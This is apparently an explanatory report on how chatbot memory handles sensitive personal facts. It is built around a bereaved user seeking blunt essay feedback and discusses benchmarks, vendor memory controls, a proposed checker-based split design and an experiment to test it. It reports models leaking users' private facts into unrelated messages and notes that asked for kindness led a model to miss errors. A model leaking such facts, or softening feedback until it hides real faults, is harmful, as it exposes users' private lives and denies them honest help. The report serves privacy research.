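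The instruction barely reduced useful personalization, so it seems worth including in any chatbot with a memory. But even a 13% error rate would be high for something as painful as a death. The chatbot could also make the opposite error by storing Ruth's request for blunt comments as a preference, then being blunt about her draft for the headstone. Similarly overgeneralized notes made Claude Opus 4.7 find flaws in sound arguments.

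CIMemories tests how models handle personal facts rather than preferences. Each of its ten invented users has about 147 facts, on topics such as health, money and relationships, and models write messages on the users' behalf to people such as doctors and loan officers. Mireshghallah and colleagues counted a fact as leaked if a model revealed it where it didn't belong even once across all of a user's tasks, with five attempts at each. By this measure, GPT-4o leaked 15% of the facts and Qwen-3 32B leaked 69%. But GPT-4o was the worst at including the facts a message needed.

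Leaks accumulate with use. GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task, 9.6% after 40, and 25.1% when it attempted each task five times. Small chances add up over many replies, as they do over many inferences about a user. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of wrongly raising the death of Ruth's father, the chance of at least one such reply in 100 would be $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

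CIMemories also found that GPT-5's leaks rose steadily when Mireshghallah and colleagues added more unsuitable facts and kept the number of useful ones constant. Storing more data can therefore lead to more frequent misuse, although the users were invented and the study didn't measure how real people would feel about it.

It is unclear whether more reasoning before a reply would help. It reduced leaks of facts in CIMemories but made models apply more unsuitable preferences in BenchPreS, perhaps because models treat preferences as instructions, which reasoning makes them follow more closely. Training shows promise. In *It Takes Two* (2026), it kept a small model's leaks below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% before training. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that further training for helpfulness, even on harmless data, can make a model worse at keeping sensitive memories out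 of contexts where they don't belong.

Newer models have replaced all the ones these benchmarks tested, and may do better. BenchPreS and CIMemories concern messages to other people, so RPEval and OP-Bench are closer to Ruth's situation.

### A check on the finished reply

As a last check, a second model can read the drafted reply and hold it back if it seems likely to hurt the user. Because it checks the actual wording, it can catch remarks that rules about storage and retrieval don't cover. For example, an ordinary filter would pass "The paragraph about your father is sentimental padding. Cut it", but a checker whose input includes the father's death could flag it.

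Such a checker may ignore the context it is given. The AI judges that Alloula and colleagues tested mostly did this when the definition of "unsafe" changed. The checker will also raise false alarms, which can outnumber the correct ones when hurtful drafts are rare. Suppose that 10 drafts in 1,000 would hurt, and that the checker catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the harmless drafts, or about 50. If it softens every draft it flags, more than 80% of its changes are unnecessary, and users who asked for blunt comments get vaguer ones.

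### Current controls in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

The three main chatbots let users see and change some of what the software remembers. The table describes the controls as the companies presented them in 2026.

| Control | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive facts | Can appear in memory if the user shares them | Stays out of memory unless the user opts in | The model aims not to make assumptions about them unasked |
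| Reviewing memory | Editable summary, and sources under some replies | Editable list of topics | Editable summary, for some users |
| Keeping subjects apart | Optional project-only memory | Separate memory for each project | Choice of which apps to connect |
| Stopping personalization | Unpersonalized temporary chat | Pausing memory in settings | Switch for each chat |

Claude comes closest to asking for consent. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, users can turn on a setting that lets it remember sensitive subjects, and a notice then appears whenever it saves something of that kind. Even with the setting on, some things stay out of memory, including criminal history and immigration status. But the same setting covers all sensitive subjects, so Ruth couldn't turn it on for her gluten allergy without also turning it on for her religion,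 though she could delete individual entries afterwards.

It is also unclear whether the switch would cover her bereavement. Anthropic's list of sensitive subjects includes health, race, religion, politics and "other similar areas", but Claude remembers everyday things by default, including the people in a user's life.

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to a fact but doesn't delete the source. This suits someone who wants the chatbot to stop bringing up a death, but it doesn't guarantee that the death will never come up or that the model will be gentler. The sources that ChatGPT shows under a reply may also leave out some of what shaped it. For a single conversation, OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes an unpersonalized mode that uses no memories, but users have to choose it before the first message.

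According to Woodward (2026) in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Gemini's connected apps are off until the user turns them on, and the model will discuss sensitive data such as health if the user asks. Its memory of past chats is on by default, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reports that the recent editable summary of Gemini's memory officially supports adults in the US with a paid plan, though it also worked on a free account elsewhere.

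Removing a fact from a model's memory is harder than these controls make it seem. Deleting a chat in ChatGPT or Claude doesn't necessarily delete a memory created from it. According to instructions Google published in early 2026, users who wanted Gemini to forget a fact from a connected app had to delete every chat that contained it and disconnect the app. Otherwise, Gemini might retrieve information about the death again from the funeral director's email.

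### Blocking, consent and a split design

Removing the bereavement from everything the model reads would prevent the remark about grief, but not the one about sentimental padding. A model that doesn't know about the bereavement has no reason to take more care over a paragraph about Ruth's father than over one about compost. Personal data could therefore also make a model safer, even when it consists of the facts people would most want a chatbot to leave alone.

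Giving the model the fact doesn't guarantee tact either. It might open with condolences that Ruth doesn't want in the middle of her work, or go easy on a weak essay. In earlier experiments, notes asking for kindness made Claude Sonnet 4.6 miss more mathematical errors. Ruth asked for blunt comments, and she could lose a university place if the chatbot hides the essay's faults.

A **full block** is easy to understand and audit. It suits facts that would rarely help with anything else, such as an old criminal conviction, but blocking a bereavement would lose too much useful context. A full block also works only if the software recognises every trace of the fact.

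**Consent per topic** would let Ruth choose between "forget this", "use it only when I bring it up" and "keep it in mind, but don't mention it". A good consent question would separate storage from use, because someone can agree to storage without agreeing to every use. Timing the question would be difficult, since someone writing a funeral notice probably wouldn't want to see a settings menu. The software could ask a week later, but that would raise the subject again. Many people would never answer, so the software would use its default setting for them.

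A **split design** would try to get the tact without the risk. **This is a proposal, not an existing product.** It would work as follows:

1. The software stores sensitive facts separately, where the writing model can't read them.
2. The writing model drafts its comments from the essay and Ruth's ordinary context.
3. A separate checker reads the draft, the request and the sensitive fact.
4. The checker may pass the draft, mark sentences to soften, or stop it. It can't add anything or give a reason.
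5. The writing model rewrites the marked sentences without learning why, and keeps every criticism.

Ruth might then read, "The paragraph about your father doesn't support your argument. Cut it to one sentence." The advice is still blunt but no longer sneering. The checker can't write text of its own, so it can't offer condolences or reveal the fact.

The design has drawbacks. The company still stores the fact, so a breach could expose it. Each reply takes longer, and false alarms would weaken useful criticism. The checker also can't make up for what the writing model leaves out, such as a kind word Ruth might have welcomed. If the chatbot were noticeably gentler whenever she mentioned her father, she might guess why.

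OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the nearest system in use. A model trained for safety work writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, and the company keeps these notes for a limited time, separately from ordinary memory. In OpenAI's own tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm, and users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the notes. But ChatGPT itself reads the notes, and they cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They also stay in use when memory is off. Using them then may be defensible when a life is at risk, but would be much harder to justify for hurt feelings, so a split design should require Ruth's agreement.

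### How to test the rules

Each rule could be tested on a separate group in an experiment like the one already proposed. That experiment would exclude recently bereaved people, so it would have to use milder facts, such as a failed driving test, that participants find somewhat sensitive and agree to let researchers use. Participants would submit a short piece of writing and ask for blunt comments. The comparison group would use a chatbot that reads the sensitive fact along with everything else.

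| Rule | What its group gets | Main comparison | What would count against the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full block | Comments from a model that never reads the fact | Full access | People are hurt as much or more |
| Consent per topic | A choice about how the chatbot may use the fact | Full access | People are hurt as much, or dislike being asked |
| Split design | Comments that a checker with the fact has reviewed | The same checker without the fact | People are hurt as much, or the comments miss more faults |

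Measuring only hurt would favour a chatbot that praised everything, so editors should list the main faults in each piece beforehand. Researchers can then count how many of them the chatbot mentions.

To test the effect of consent, researchers should compare everyone who was given the choice to let a chatbot use a painful fact with everyone who wasn't. Counting only those who said yes would be misleading, because they may already be harder to hurt.

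The split design needs the extra comparison with a checker that lacks the personal fact, because any checker that softens criticism might reduce hurt. If that checker reduced hurt just as much, there would be no reason to store the fact. To test for leaks, researchers could show outsiders the final comments and two possible facts about the writer, then ask which fact is true. If the outsiders were right clearly more than half the time, the softened comments would be revealing the fact.

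Researchers could test the softening efficiently by running the checker on every draft and randomising only the drafts it flags, sending half as written and half softened. If the checker flagged one draft in ten and softening reduced hurt by 0.5 standard deviations in those, they would need about 63 flagged drafts in each half, or about 1,260 participants in all. Comparing whole groups would take about 6,300 people per group, by the same calculation as before, because the average reduction across all replies would be only 0.05 standard deviations.
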